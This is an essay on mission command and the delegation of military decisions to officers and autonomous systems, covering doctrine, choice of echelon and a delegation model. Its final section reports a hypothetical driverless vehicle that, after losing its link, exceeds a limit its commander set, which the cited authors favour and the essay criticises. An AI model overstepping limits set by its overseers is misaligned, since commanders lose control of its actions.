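# Mission command and the delegation of authority in AI-enabled military forces

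## Command, delegation and machine autonomy

Under mission command, superiors state what they want achieved and why, and subordinates decide how. Armies developed it for human officers, but they now also field autonomous systems, machines that choose some of their own actions once a person has activated them. A commander can therefore delegate a decision to a junior officer or to software.

Suppose a platoon flies armed drones for a brigade, and one of its aircraft finds an enemy air-defence launcher that will move out of sight within a few minutes. The brigade commander has kept engagement authority, the right to order or permit an attack, at his own headquarters, and the radio link to that headquarters has just failed. The lieutenant in charge can attack without permission or hold fire and lose the target. If jamming then also cuts the link between the lieutenant and the aircraft, the aircraft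 follows its lost-link behaviour, the instructions for when it cannot reach its operators. It flies home, circles until the link returns, or attacks, depending on what somebody chose days or months earlier without knowing about this launcher.

Such failures are common in war. In Ukraine both sides have had trouble communicating because the electromagnetic spectrum is so crowded, according to *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*, an essay from the British staff course for majors. The U.S. Army's operational guidance of October 2026 describes the Army's own communications as "overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links", as The Vanguard USA reported in *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026).

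### Authority, responsibility, accountability

Authority is the right to decide and to give orders that others must obey. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) distinguishes official authority, which law and regulation attach to rank and position, from personal authority, which a leader earns through skill, reputation and example. Responsibility is the duty to complete a task and accept the result as one's own. Accountability means having to answer to someone for that result.

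A commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. If the brigade commander had delegated engagement authority to the lieutenant and she had hit an ambulance, she would answer to him for how she used that authority, and he would answer to his own superior for what his brigade had done. The U.S. Army calls commanders "solely" responsible and accountable for their subordinates' actions. This is slightly at odds with its rule that subordinates are accountable too, but the Army clearly means that delegation does not reduce the superior's responsibility.

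Command is legal authority over a force and responsibility for what it does. Control is directing and adjusting the force's activities during a mission. The brigade commander exercised command when he told the platoon to blind the enemy's air defences before dawn. His staff exercised control when they moved the platoon's search area five kilometres north. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) draw much the same boundary, with command setting the intent and starting conditions and control modifying those conditions as the situation changes. They value this account because it leaves open who, or what, performs each function.

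Official definitions are less clear-cut. Australian doctrine treats control as a kind of authority that a commander holds over part of another organisation's activities. In *Understanding Command and Control*, Alberts and Hayes (2006) complain that such definitions, written by committees, are "politically rather than scientifically correct" and of little use for analysis.

### From Jena to NATO

The U.S. Army's account of mission command begins with Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena, which set off decades of reform under Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and later Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. The reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, but could use a passing opportunity only if they had the authority to act. Moltke held that no plan could extend with any certainty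 beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He therefore wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to subordinates. He argued that a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and multiplied his own until he could no longer do it. Prussia tried the method in its wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870, and the German regulations of 1888 codified it. It became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

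Historians dispute that the descent was so direct, and the manual's account of it is careless. It dates Jena to 1809 (it was 1806) and calls the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 "Franco-Russian". War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) describes the idea's origins in American history as "more diffuse". Philip Sheridan and Emory Upton, generals of the Civil War era, wanted to combine Prussian technology and mobilisation with American tactics. After the Second World War, Generals William DePuy and Donn Starry looked instead to how outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front. The U.S. Army also cites American precedents, including a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses Grant gave William Sherman his objective and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Grant wrote that 24 years before the German regulations appeared.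 Either the practice was never uniquely Prussian, or later doctrine writers have applied a German term to good generalship of any origin.

British officers had practical reasons for the same habit. *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed* recounts that in the Falklands campaign of 1982 the radios of 3 Commando Brigade were insecure, so its commander gave his orders in person before battle. He specified what he wanted done but not how, because his battalion commanders would otherwise have had to wait for another meeting or risk using the radio. Decentralised decision-making is now central to British and Australian army doctrine, and NATO has made mission command its command philosophy. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing other research, that Western forces differ considerably in how they apply it.

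The U.S. Army's 2012 doctrine made the term "mission command" too broad by using it for a philosophy, a system and a field of staff activity, and it dropped the term "command and control". The 2019 manual restored "command and control", partly to match the vocabulary of the other services and of allies, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. Mission command has since meant one approach to command and control. The revision also responded to complaints that the doctrine was insincere. Gen. Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, conceded in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers saw a gap between doctrine and practice.

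### The seven principles

The U.S. Army names seven principles that make mission command possible:

- **Competence.** Commanders, subordinates and teams can do their jobs to standard, and superiors keep assessing whether they can.
- **Mutual trust.** Superiors and subordinates have confidence that they can rely on one another, and they build it over time through shared experience.
- **Shared understanding.** Everyone involved has a common grasp of the situation, the purpose and the problem, though not necessarily the same solution.
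- **Commander's intent.** The commander personally writes a short statement of the purpose and the desired end state, from which subordinates judge what to do when the plan fails.
- **Mission orders.** Orders set out the results a unit must attain and leave the method to its leader.
- **Disciplined initiative.** Subordinates have a duty to act without or beyond specific orders when those orders no longer fit, within the limits of the intent.
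- **Risk acceptance.** Commanders weigh risks, reduce what they can and accept the remainder, but do not gamble.

The U.S. Army's *Understanding mission command* records that the 2012 list had six entries. Competence was added later, which makes freedom of action depend on a judgement about the people who receive it. A commander can write intent and mission orders in an afternoon, but competence and trust take much longer to build, and according to the manual there are few shortcuts to trust.

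Disciplined initiative matters most to the lieutenant who can see the launcher, and doctrine describes it fairly exactly. A subordinate follows the plan until she realises it no longer suits the situation. She then asks whether the benefit of departing from it outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether her action would further her commander's intent. If there is time, she reports the new situation and recommends a course of action. If she cannot reach her commander, or the opportunity will not wait, she must depart from her orders. If she is unsure whether to call or act, she should act, provided she stays within the intent. When conditions are calmer, the Army wants subordinates to report what they mean to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it, which is known as command by negation.

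None of this clearly entitles her to fire. Under the same manual, commanders should identify the decisions that only they may take, and soldiers must still follow the rules of engagement. Her commander withheld engagement authority, and losing radio contact does not give it to her. She could use her initiative to keep the launcher in sight, move a second aircraft closer or look for another way to reach headquarters. A commander who wants her to be able to attack when the link fails must give her that authority beforehand.

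### Who decides, who talks to whom, who knows what

"Centralised" and "decentralised" are imprecise terms for arrangements like the brigade's. Working with a NATO research group, Alberts and Hayes proposed three dimensions along which any command arrangement can vary: the allocation of decision rights (who may make which decision without asking), the pattern of interaction among the people and organisations involved, and the distribution of information. *C2 Agility* (2017), a later presentation of the framework, illustrates each dimension with a contrast: central or decentralised decisions, fixed vertical channels or groupings that form around a task, and information shared on a "need to know" or a "need to share" basis.

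A force can move along one dimension and neglect the others. The brigade commander might give the lieutenant the right to attack launchers. If the lieutenant can talk only to her superiors, she cannot ask the neighbouring battalion whether it has a patrol near the target. If nobody has sent her the current positions of friendly troops, she cannot safely use that right. Mission command requires movement along all three dimensions, since the U.S. Army wants to push decisions, conversation between neighbouring units and information down to lower levels together.

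Alberts and Hayes insist on measuring an organisation's position in the framework by how it operates in practice, not by its regulations. Tradition, culture and the level of training can all lead to a decision being made by someone other than its formal holder. They also expect one force to occupy several positions at once, with its intelligence staff working differently from its logisticians and crisis management differently from open war. According to the International C2 Institute's *Codes of Best Practice*, a later NATO group built a maturity model on the framework in 2010, with approaches ranging from "Conflicted C2" to "Edge C2". The word "maturity" suggests that higher levels are better, whereas *C2 Agility* proposes, as a hypothesis for testing, that the right approach depends on the task and the circumstances.

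Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents can shift all three dimensions without anyone ordering a reorganisation. These agents are programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal over many steps and choose tools and sources as they go. An agent that selects which sensors to query determines what information the commander has when he decides, so in practice it holds a decision right, even if none has been formally assigned to it. Agents that pass tasks to one another replace exchanges that staff officers used to handle. An agent's stored memory gives the next watch accumulated context that earlier watches never had. Richard and colleagues infer these effects from the properties of such systems and have not measured them in a working headquarters.

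### In, on and out of the loop

A separate set of terms describes a person's role in relation to a machine. These terms refer to a "loop", the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, which the American strategist John Boyd described as observe, orient, decide, act.

With a human *in the loop*, the machine may find a target and propose an attack, but it waits until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine attacks without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine finds and attacks the target and nobody can intervene in time, although people set its task and limits beforehand.

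A system with a human in the loop needs approval before it attacks, whereas one with a human on the loop, like an officer under command by negation, can proceed unless a superior objects. When jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs approval for each attack cannot fire. A supervised drone can continue with nobody able to intervene, unless its designers have programmed it to stop when it loses contact.

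Hepworth and colleagues report that there is no universal definition of a fully autonomous weapon and that most researchers regard autonomy as a matter of degree. The test they find most often cited, from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, is whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon can pass this test even with a supervisor watching, because the test concerns what the machine can do alone. Hepworth and colleagues think that as machines become more autonomous, the human role moves from control towards command, but they find that several principles of mission command apply only partly to machines.

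The loop terms also omit rank. They indicate whether a person can approve or stop an attack, but not whether that person is the lieutenant, the brigade commander or a general two levels higher. Richard and colleagues find the same gap in cycle models generally, which describe a single decision-maker and omit the boundaries of authorisation and the communication between levels of command.

### Two directions of delegation

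Commanders therefore delegate to both people and machines, but the word means something slightly different in each case. A lieutenant who receives authority becomes accountable for how she uses it, and she can refuse an unlawful order. When commanders "delegate" to a drone, they let its software make a choice within a mission envelope, the stated limits on task, area, time, targets and conditions. The drone holds no legal authority and is not accountable for that choice, so responsibility stays with the people who set the limits and launched it.

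A force can be generous in one direction and strict in the other. The table applies each combination to the drone platoon.

| | Strict with machines | Generous with machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous with people** | The lieutenant may attack on her own judgement. The aircraft needs an operator's approval for every attack and flies home if it loses its link. | The lieutenant may attack on her own judgement. She may also send aircraft to find and attack launchers within an envelope that she sets. |
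| **Strict with people** | The lieutenant must wait for brigade headquarters. The aircraft needs an operator's approval for every attack and flies home if it loses its link. | Brigade headquarters sets the envelope and the lieutenant may not change it. Once launched, the aircraft attacks any launcher it recognises there, with or without a link. |

Talk of "decentralised" drone warfare tends to hide the bottom-right cell. Lt. Col. Eric Steele, in a 2020 student paper summarised in US Army Transformation and Training Command's *Mission Command*, suggests that commanders could issue mission-type orders to drone swarms as pre-programmed mission profiles. He presents this as a form of mission command because tactical commanders could then manoeuvre without constant direction from above. But if a senior headquarters writes the profile and loads it straight into the aircraft, the lieutenant has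 nothing left to decide, even though the machine has wide freedom in the air. Dash Dalrymple, in a 2024 thesis summarised on the same page, worries that handing decisions to AI removes a check that human subordinates provide, because they can refuse an unethical order. An army that trusts its lieutenants for that reason may want to keep its drones under tight control, as in the top-left cell.

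## Choosing which echelon decides

The brigade commander kept engagement authority at his own headquarters, so the lieutenant was not allowed to attack the launcher once the radio failed. The commander may still have been right to keep that authority. If the launcher stood two kilometres from a neutral country, or if the only weapon that could reach it was one of the brigade's last four missiles, most officers would want somebody more senior to decide. Hill and Niemi (2017) propose in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that in such cases the decision should go to whoever can make it best and soon enough to make a difference. That person may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far behind it.

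### Six questions

To choose which echelon should decide, a commander can ask who has the best information, how long the decision can wait, whether communications links will keep working, how scarce or interdependent the assets are, how much political damage a mistake would do, and how competent the subordinate is.

Hill and Niemi distinguish situational awareness (knowing what is happening) from situational understanding (knowing why, and what to do about it). The lieutenant has better awareness of the tree line her aircraft is circling, and much of what she knows never gets into a report. The corps staff may understand better why a launcher has appeared there. Headquarters may also have better awareness in a fight over radio signals or computer networks, which nobody can perceive without instruments.

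When a unit can act alone, urgency usually favours letting the lower level decide, because a request takes time to go up and come back. *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, Miller's article for the Australian Army about fighting along coasts and among islands, describes a case where several units must act together. A cyber attack blinds the enemy's air defences for a few minutes, and artillery, aircraft and infantry must all act before the defences recover. Urgency then favours a higher headquarters, because one order from above is quicker than negotiation among equals.

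Communication can fail even when the link works. Hill and Niemi list accuracy, detail and timeliness as separate qualities of a message, and an order can arrive on time with a crucial detail missing. Miller writes that units facing a capable enemy may also switch off working radios to avoid detection.

Decisions about scarce assets move to a higher headquarters because only it can compare the claims on them. Miller includes satellites in this group, along with cyber units, whose operations are hard to confine to one battalion's area. Uncertain supply also moves decisions up, because a commander who does not know when the next shipment will arrive cannot let one subordinate use up the stock.

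Political risk is also a reason to have a higher echelon decide. Hill and Niemi cite the naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, when a local commander's bad decision might have led to nuclear war. They think social media has made more tactical decisions politically important.

Competence is the hardest factor to judge from a distance. The U.S. Marine Corps wrote in 1996 that the right method of control depended "perhaps most of all" on "the qualities of our people". A subordinate can also be competent at one decision but not at another. The lieutenant may be expert at finding launchers but have no training in judging whether a launcher is worth a missile that the corps cannot replace.

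The commander considers these answers in sequence rather than adding them into a score. Time and communication links come first because they rule out any headquarters that cannot reply before the opportunity passes. Among the remaining levels, he can weigh information and competence against scarcity and political risk. If the only level that can reply in time is one he would never trust with the decision, he has to accept that the force will sometimes let a target escape.

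### A drone, a missile and a border

The table applies the questions to three decisions that might come up in the same brigade on the same morning.

| | Moving a reconnaissance drone | Firing a scarce long-range missile | Striking near a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best information** | Platoon | Joint headquarters, which knows the other targets and the remaining stock | Platoon on the target, theatre headquarters on the political risk |
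| **Time available** | Seconds or minutes | Minutes to hours | Often minutes |
| **If the link fails** | Platoon carries on | Battery fires only at targets released beforehand | Platoon holds fire |
| **Scarcity and interdependence** | Low | High | Usually low |
| **Cost of a mistake** | One aircraft | No missile left for a better target | A clash with another state |
| **Competence required** | Flying and searching | Comparing targets across a theatre | Judging another government's reaction |
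| **Level** | Platoon | Corps or joint headquarters | Theatre headquarters or government |

The drone is the easy case, but it stops being easy if that drone is the only one correcting the fire of the brigade's guns. Moving it then affects people the lieutenant cannot see, and the artillery headquarters has a claim on the aircraft.

Splitting the missile decision between headquarters and the battery commander helps. Headquarters should choose the target, since only it can weigh hitting an air-defence launcher now against saving the missile for the warship that might come into range tomorrow. The battery commander should choose where to hide, when to move and which firing position to use, because he knows the ground and his crew's lives depend on speed. A joint commander who expects jamming can also authorise the battery in advance to fire a fixed number of missiles at a named class of target.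 This risks wasting some missiles, but the battery can still fire if the enemy cuts off its radio.

When the launcher is near the border, the lieutenant knows more about it than the general does, but less about the dangers of attacking it. The general can keep the decision on strikes within ten kilometres of the border and delegate those farther away.

### What delegation costs

Economists have studied a simplified version of this choice. Suppose the brigade must place a drone search area somewhere along a ten-kilometre valley. Call the near end 0 and the far end 1, and let *x* be the best place for the commander. The lieutenant knows *x*, but the commander knows only that every value is equally likely. She wants the search area 0.1 (one kilometre) further forward than he does, because her platoon gains most from early warning while the whole brigade bears the loss of aircraft. This gap is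 her bias, *b*. The commander's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen place and *x*, so a two-kilometre error is four times as bad for him as a one-kilometre error.

If he delegates, she always puts the search area at *x* + *b*. His loss is *b*², or 0.01, wherever *x* happens to be.

If he decides alone and knows nothing, his best choice is the middle of the valley. His average loss is then the variance of *x*, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, if *x* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

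The commander could also ask the lieutenant where *x* is and then decide for himself. If he believed her, she would report a point one kilometre too far forward and get what she wanted. Knowing this, he would subtract a kilometre, so she would add another, and exact reports would become worthless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the informed party can still credibly report which of several intervals contains the truth. Here there can be two intervals, "near" (0 to 0.3) and "far" (0.3 to 1). The commander picks 0.15 if he hears "near" and 0.65 if he hears "far". When *x* is exactly 0.3, the lieutenant wants 0.4, which is equally distant from both, so she gains nothing by misreporting whether *x* is below or above 0.3. A third interval does not fit, because each must be 4*b*, or 0.4, longer than the one before it.

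*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which applies the same model to the honesty of language models, gives the average loss as the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12. For this valley that is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, three times the loss from delegating. A clearer radio would not reduce the loss, which comes from the lieutenant's incentives in reporting. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy talk* that a little random error in transmission can even improve the result.

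The same arithmetic for other values of the bias gives these average losses:

| Lieutenant's bias | Delegate | Decide after her report | Decide knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (500 m) | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 (1 km) | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 (2 km) | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 (3 km) | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, established the general result that a superior does better to delegate than to ask for reports unless the conflict of interest is large relative to his own uncertainty. In the valley example, delegation does worse only when the lieutenant wants the search area about 2.9 kilometres or more too far forward, and at that point her reports are also useless.

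Dessein also found cases in which the superior should delegate to an intermediary, such as, in an army, a battalion between brigade and platoon. He found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off unless the superior's and subordinate's interests conflict extremely. This seems to count against command by negation, which depends on a veto. But his model assumes that the superior knows less than the subordinate, whereas a brigade commander may forbid a strike because he knows of a friendly patrol that the lieutenant has not heard about.

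### When better sensors justify central control

If headquarters has its own cameras and satellites, central control is better only when the commander's remaining error variance is below *b*². This variance is the average squared error left after he has used everything he knows, including his subordinate's reports.

This condition is hard to meet. With no information, the commander's typical error is about 2.9 kilometres, the square root of 0.083 on the valley's scale. Sensors that halved this error would reduce the variance to about 0.021, but the loss from delegating would still be about half that. Headquarters should take the decision back only if its typical error falls below one kilometre. If training and a clear statement of intent cut the lieutenant's bias to 500 metres, that threshold also falls to 500 metres.

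The lieutenant may misjudge *x* too. If her errors average zero and have a variance of *s*², the expected loss from delegating is *b*² + *s*². The commander should keep the decision only if his own remaining variance is smaller than that sum. A clearer explanation of the purpose reduces *b*, and practice or a better picture of the battlefield reduces *s*.

The model omits delay. If the launcher moves while a request travels up to headquarters and the answer travels back, the answer is out of date when it arrives, even if headquarters had perfect information. The model also omits the enemy, who can jam the reports, deceive the sensors or destroy the headquarters. Both omissions make central control look better than it is. Squared loss also fits some decisions badly, because it penalizes errors of the same size equally. Misplacing a search area by a kilometre is far less serious than missing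 a target by a kilometre and hitting a village across the border.

Another omission is coordination, which more often favours deciding at the centre. Miller cites work by the economists Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos, who found that decentralised organisations adapt better to surprises but have more difficulty coordinating their parts. His military example comes from Jack Watling's account of offensives in Ukraine. Drones survey a sector, drones and artillery isolate it, and more artillery and ground robots wear down and pin the defenders. Tanks and infantry close in only after that, because a company commander who attacked earlier would lose his company.

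Even so, a need for coordination does not always justify central control. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek modelled companies whose division managers hold local information and pursue their own interests. They found that as coordination became more important, managers shared more useful information with each other and less with head office. Decentralisation could therefore work better even when coordination mattered far more than adaptation to local conditions. For the drone platoon, this argument depends on the lieutenant being able to talk directly to the neighbouring battalion. If every message must pass through brigade headquarters, the case for central control is much stronger.

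Real subordinates may also be more honest than the model assumes. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested this with managers and workers in a laboratory. One of three projects had to be chosen, and only the worker knew which of four situations had arisen. In three of them both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could decide after hearing from the worker, let the worker choose freely, or let the worker choose with some projects barred. In theory, a manager who delegates should leave all three projects open if the chance that both want the same one exceeds 70 per cent, bar one if it is between about 52 and 70 per cent, and leave only one open below that.

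Managers who delegated did impose tighter restrictions when interests diverged. But the chance of agreement had no consistent effect on whether they delegated, and many kept the decision. Keeping it did them less harm than simple versions of the theory predict, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. An army could expect at least as much honesty from officers who share a profession and face punishment for false reports, though the experiment did not test that. The general also bars some options when he draws his line ten kilometres from the frontier, and he keeps the benefit of the lieutenant's knowledge everywhere except where a difference in judgement could start a war.

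### Objections to delegation as the default

Mission command favours delegation by default. Hill and Niemi object to this default and propose "flexive command", in which a commander moves control up or down the chain of command depending on how fast the decision cycle runs, how complex the problem is, how difficult communication is and what the political consequences of failure would be.

They argue from history that successful armies have both centralized and delegated decisions. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple depended on holding formation, so independent decisions inside the ranks would have ruined them. Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus, who reformed European armies around massed musket fire, also tightened control over their formations. Miller notes that even the standard example of successful delegation, the German army of the Second World War, is in doubt. The historian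 David Stahel argues that it mostly controlled its tactical units centrally, and that its senior commanders often ignored their superiors' intent instead of exercising disciplined initiative within it.

Hill and Niemi also think that advocates of mission command overrate speed. George Custer decided quickly at the Little Bighorn and lost his command, while Fabius Maximus saved Rome by refusing to give Hannibal the battle he wanted. A commander can also gain time by slowing the enemy, as special forces do when they surround a building and wait.

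Hill and Niemi are less convincing on talent. They argue that real understanding is rare, so an army should use technology to extend the reach of its best minds instead of relying on every lieutenant to be brilliant. They give the example of Apollo 13, whose crew could not have improvised an air filter without engineers on the ground. But the engineers had hours and a working radio, and were not under attack. Hill and Niemi also say little about how an army would identify its best minds before the battle. If officers' ability varies as much as Hill and Niemi say, generals' ability varies too, and a poor decision at corps headquarters affects far more soldiers than one in a platoon.

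Miller reaches a similar position for different reasons. He accepts that delegation suited the twentieth century, when firepower forced troops to spread out until their commanders could no longer see or hear them. Satellites and helmet cameras have since restored some of that view, and operations now combine more kinds of force that must coordinate. A single shot also matters more in coastal warfare, since a missile battery may sink a billion-dollar destroyer. He would still delegate when infantry fight in jungle, where trees hide the enemy from drones and small units must decide for themselves. He recommends that Australian soldiers train under both styles and practise switching between them, in line with Australian doctrine of 2024, which treats command as a spectrum. Apart from Watling's observations in Ukraine, he reasons mainly from hypothetical operations, so his case for more central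 control on coasts remains largely untested.

In *Command: The Twenty-First-Century General* (2019), a study of divisional headquarters, the sociologist Anthony King argues that operations have become too complicated for one commander to direct. He says command has become collective, with generals sharing decisions in a close team of deputies, staff officers and subordinate commanders. If he is right, "which echelon decides" is sometimes the wrong question, because decisions emerge from continuous discussion between levels. But the team needs working communications, and the brigade must know who may order the attack when the discussion breaks off. The law also requires a commander who answers for the result.

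Defenders of delegation have a good reply to the general objection. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* holds that only intent should be central, and that centralising more than the minimum contradicts the original Prussian idea. Miller himself concedes that jamming, hacking and the need for radio silence will preserve some of the lieutenant's advantage, and that no general can absorb everything his sensors collect. The official positions have also moved closer together. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual, published two years after Hill and Niemi's article, calls for decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation". The two sides still disagree about which of them must justify itself when the situation is unclear.

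### Whether AI pulls decisions up or pushes them down

AI could reduce errors by headquarters, the lieutenant, or both. The argument over its effect involves several claims, and the evidence differs for each.

One argument for letting higher echelons decide is that AI will let headquarters see far more. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) compares the German 7th Panzer Division in France in 1940 with the U.S. 1st Marine Division on its march into Iraq in 2003. No German headquarters could have controlled the panzer division in detail with the radios of the time. In 2003, the whole chain of command above the Marines watched their advance from a distance. AI extends this trend by sorting more images and reports than any staff could read. In Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services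 Institute calls the argument for an "all-empowered theater commander" perfectly coherent and says such commanders can be lethal "when everything goes right".

In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld described the history of command as an endless quest for certainty. Better communications had never satisfied it, and he doubted that future technology would. An army facing uncertainty can try to process more information, or it can organise itself so that each part needs less, and van Creveld preferred the second approach. Hill and Niemi answer that although no system has overcome the fog of war yet, past failure proves nothing about future technology.

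Van Creveld's position is the safer one to plan on because the enemy will attack headquarters and their communications. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that a conventional command post on the Ukrainian front survives for minutes. A buried headquarters still depends on hundreds of links that an enemy can jam or hack. AI can help by rerouting messages around a broken relay and giving target coordinates priority over video, but a headquarters will often have less information once the fighting starts, and the least at the worst moments.

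A separate claim is that commanders who can watch an operation will interfere in it. The Marine example only partly supports this, since the division commander's superiors chose to leave him his autonomy. Simonetti and Tripodi have a stronger case in Afghanistan, where the theatre commander often held the authority to approve targets for squad and platoon operations. But civilian deaths were also politically damaging in that campaign, so commanders might have kept this authority even with much poorer cameras. The two examples show that surveillance makes micromanagement possible and that some commanders give in to it, but both predate current AI and do not measure how much AI adds to the problem.

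Hill and Niemi also conclude that autonomous systems at the front will move meaningful control to higher echelons, because a lieutenant cannot follow a swarm of robots fast enough to improve its decisions during an attack. Simonetti and Tripodi likewise expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting while decisions become more centralised. They warn that senior leaders in direct contact with the front may bypass the headquarters in between. But a general cannot follow the swarm either, so its speed alone does not show that control will move up. Speed moves the human decision from the attack to the time before launch, when either a general or the lieutenant could set the target, area and limits.

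The opposing view is that AI will give junior leaders enough context to act alone. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) offers the most detailed version, called the condensation-distillation framework. Condensation turns drone footage, reports and other raw material into structured records, linked by meaning and by the relationships between people, places and events. Distillation then searches those records for answers to the few questions the commander has marked as critical. Instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander gets one message that the main supply route is out of action, with a recommended alternative route. Because the message is short, it can also get through when jamming leaves little bandwidth.

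Matei and Reed want large amounts of information to flow up and only what each unit needs to flow down. This reduces overload but creates two difficulties for mission command. Headquarters receives the full picture, which Matei and Reed acknowledge tempts commanders to interfere. The lieutenant sees only information selected to answer someone else's questions, and when the plan fails, she may need a fact that nobody marked as critical. She would be better off with a short message and the right to search the underlying records when her link allows it.

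Their evidence is thin. The opening scene, in which a Ukrainian captain uses such a system to call a strike, is fictional, and their measures of information flow are conceptual. They do cite a simulation at the U.S. Military Academy in which AI aids cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. This is useful, but it would help a general who kept the decision as much as a lieutenant who was given it.

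There is better evidence that the necessary equipment can reach the front. Breaking Defense reports that the firm Royce GEO field-tested a laptop that downloads satellite images over Starlink and recognises objects in them with a slimmed-down AI model. Kaushal expects small forward command posts to plan complicated operations with AI instead of large staffs, which would make the posts harder to find and destroy. AI staff work raises the separate problem of whether the commander would still be making the decision. Superiors must also be willing to give up control over decisions, and Chinese military writers disagree among themselves about that, as Western officers do.

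*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* concludes that AI strengthens the pull towards both central control and delegation, and that commanders should keep adjusting how much authority they delegate. They might take control back to synchronise a strike by several services, then return it as the battle becomes more confused. This approach fits the six questions well, since their answers can change within an hour, but it adds a risk that a fixed arrangement avoids. If the brigade commander gives the lieutenant authority to attack at dawn and withdraws it at noon, jamming may keep the second order from reaching her. Unless the first order included an expiry time, she will go on attacking with authority that he believes he has withdrawn.

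## Choosing what a machine may decide

The lieutenant who goes on attacking after noon might still stop on her own. If friendly vehicles appear where she expected launchers, or she hears that a ceasefire has begun, she will see that her orders no longer fit. A drone with the same orders will stop only if its designers gave it a way to detect the change and an instruction to act on it. So after deciding that the lieutenant may attack launchers, the brigade commander still has to decide whether her drones may.

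### Why a machine is not another subordinate

In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) judged whether an armed robot could meet each of the U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command. He started from the view that mission command is for people commanding people, because machines feel neither fear nor comradeship and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. Hepworth and colleagues reassessed six of the principles, leaving out competence, which Bunker thought a machine could have. They were more optimistic than he was about four of them.

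| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutual trust** | No | No |
| **Shared understanding** | Partly | Yes, in the form of a working model |
| **Commander's intent** | Partly | Yes |
| **Mission orders** | Partly | Yes |
| **Disciplined initiative** | Partly | Yes, inside set bounds |
| **Risk acceptance** | Yes | Yes |

Trust between officers is mutual. A lieutenant takes risks because she expects her commander to defend her if a reasonable decision turns out badly, and he gives her latitude because he has watched her work. A drone doesn't need defending, so only the commander's trust in the drone remains, which Hepworth and colleagues call confidence in the machine within stated bounds. In a 2019 essay for The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Mark McCallum doubts that even this will come easily to people who are personally liable for the outcome or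 whose lives depend on it. He argues that officers can trust one another because armed forces train, test and hold them to account, and that machines would need equivalents.

*The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground. The soldiers thought drones were riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more willing to use them. Michael calls the survey limited. Most of the drones it covered also had remote human pilots, so it offers little evidence about trust in software.

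Bunker's mixed verdict on shared understanding holds up better than the revision by Hepworth and colleagues. Viher (2020), a Croatian brigadier who reviewed Bunker's paper, explains that Bunker allowed machines a logical understanding of a mission but no moral one. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a machine can hold a working model of the objectives and constraints, and that this is enough. But they also write that nobody has measured, formalised or even defined what a machine understands, and that researchers have so far questioned only the humans. A drone's model may include the launcher's position and every no-fire area on the map, but not the refugees who started using the road this morning or the reason their presence matters.

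Intent and orders raise the same difficulty. Bunker thought that a machine could follow them only where the problem had a clear mathematical definition, and that battlefields seldom offer one. Hepworth and colleagues point out that a statement of goals and limits, with the method left open, suits a planning program very well, but they concede that somebody must first translate the intent into a form the machine can process. A human subordinate fills gaps in an order from years of shared training, while the translator has to find the gaps beforehand, which makes wording the limits a large subject in itself.

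The argument for machine initiative rests on a hypothetical case from Hepworth and colleagues, in which a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander picks one of three routes and tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour will add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the news reaches him partway through.

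Most people would want a human driver to do the same. But the vehicle gained freedom because it lost its link, whereas the lieutenant gained none when her radio failed. Applied to an armed drone, the rule would let the enemy widen the drone's authority by jamming it. In the story, the vehicle also exceeds a limit that its commander set before it left, and Hepworth and colleagues count this in its favour. Unlike a detour with a patient on board, an attack outside the permitted area is not forgivable.

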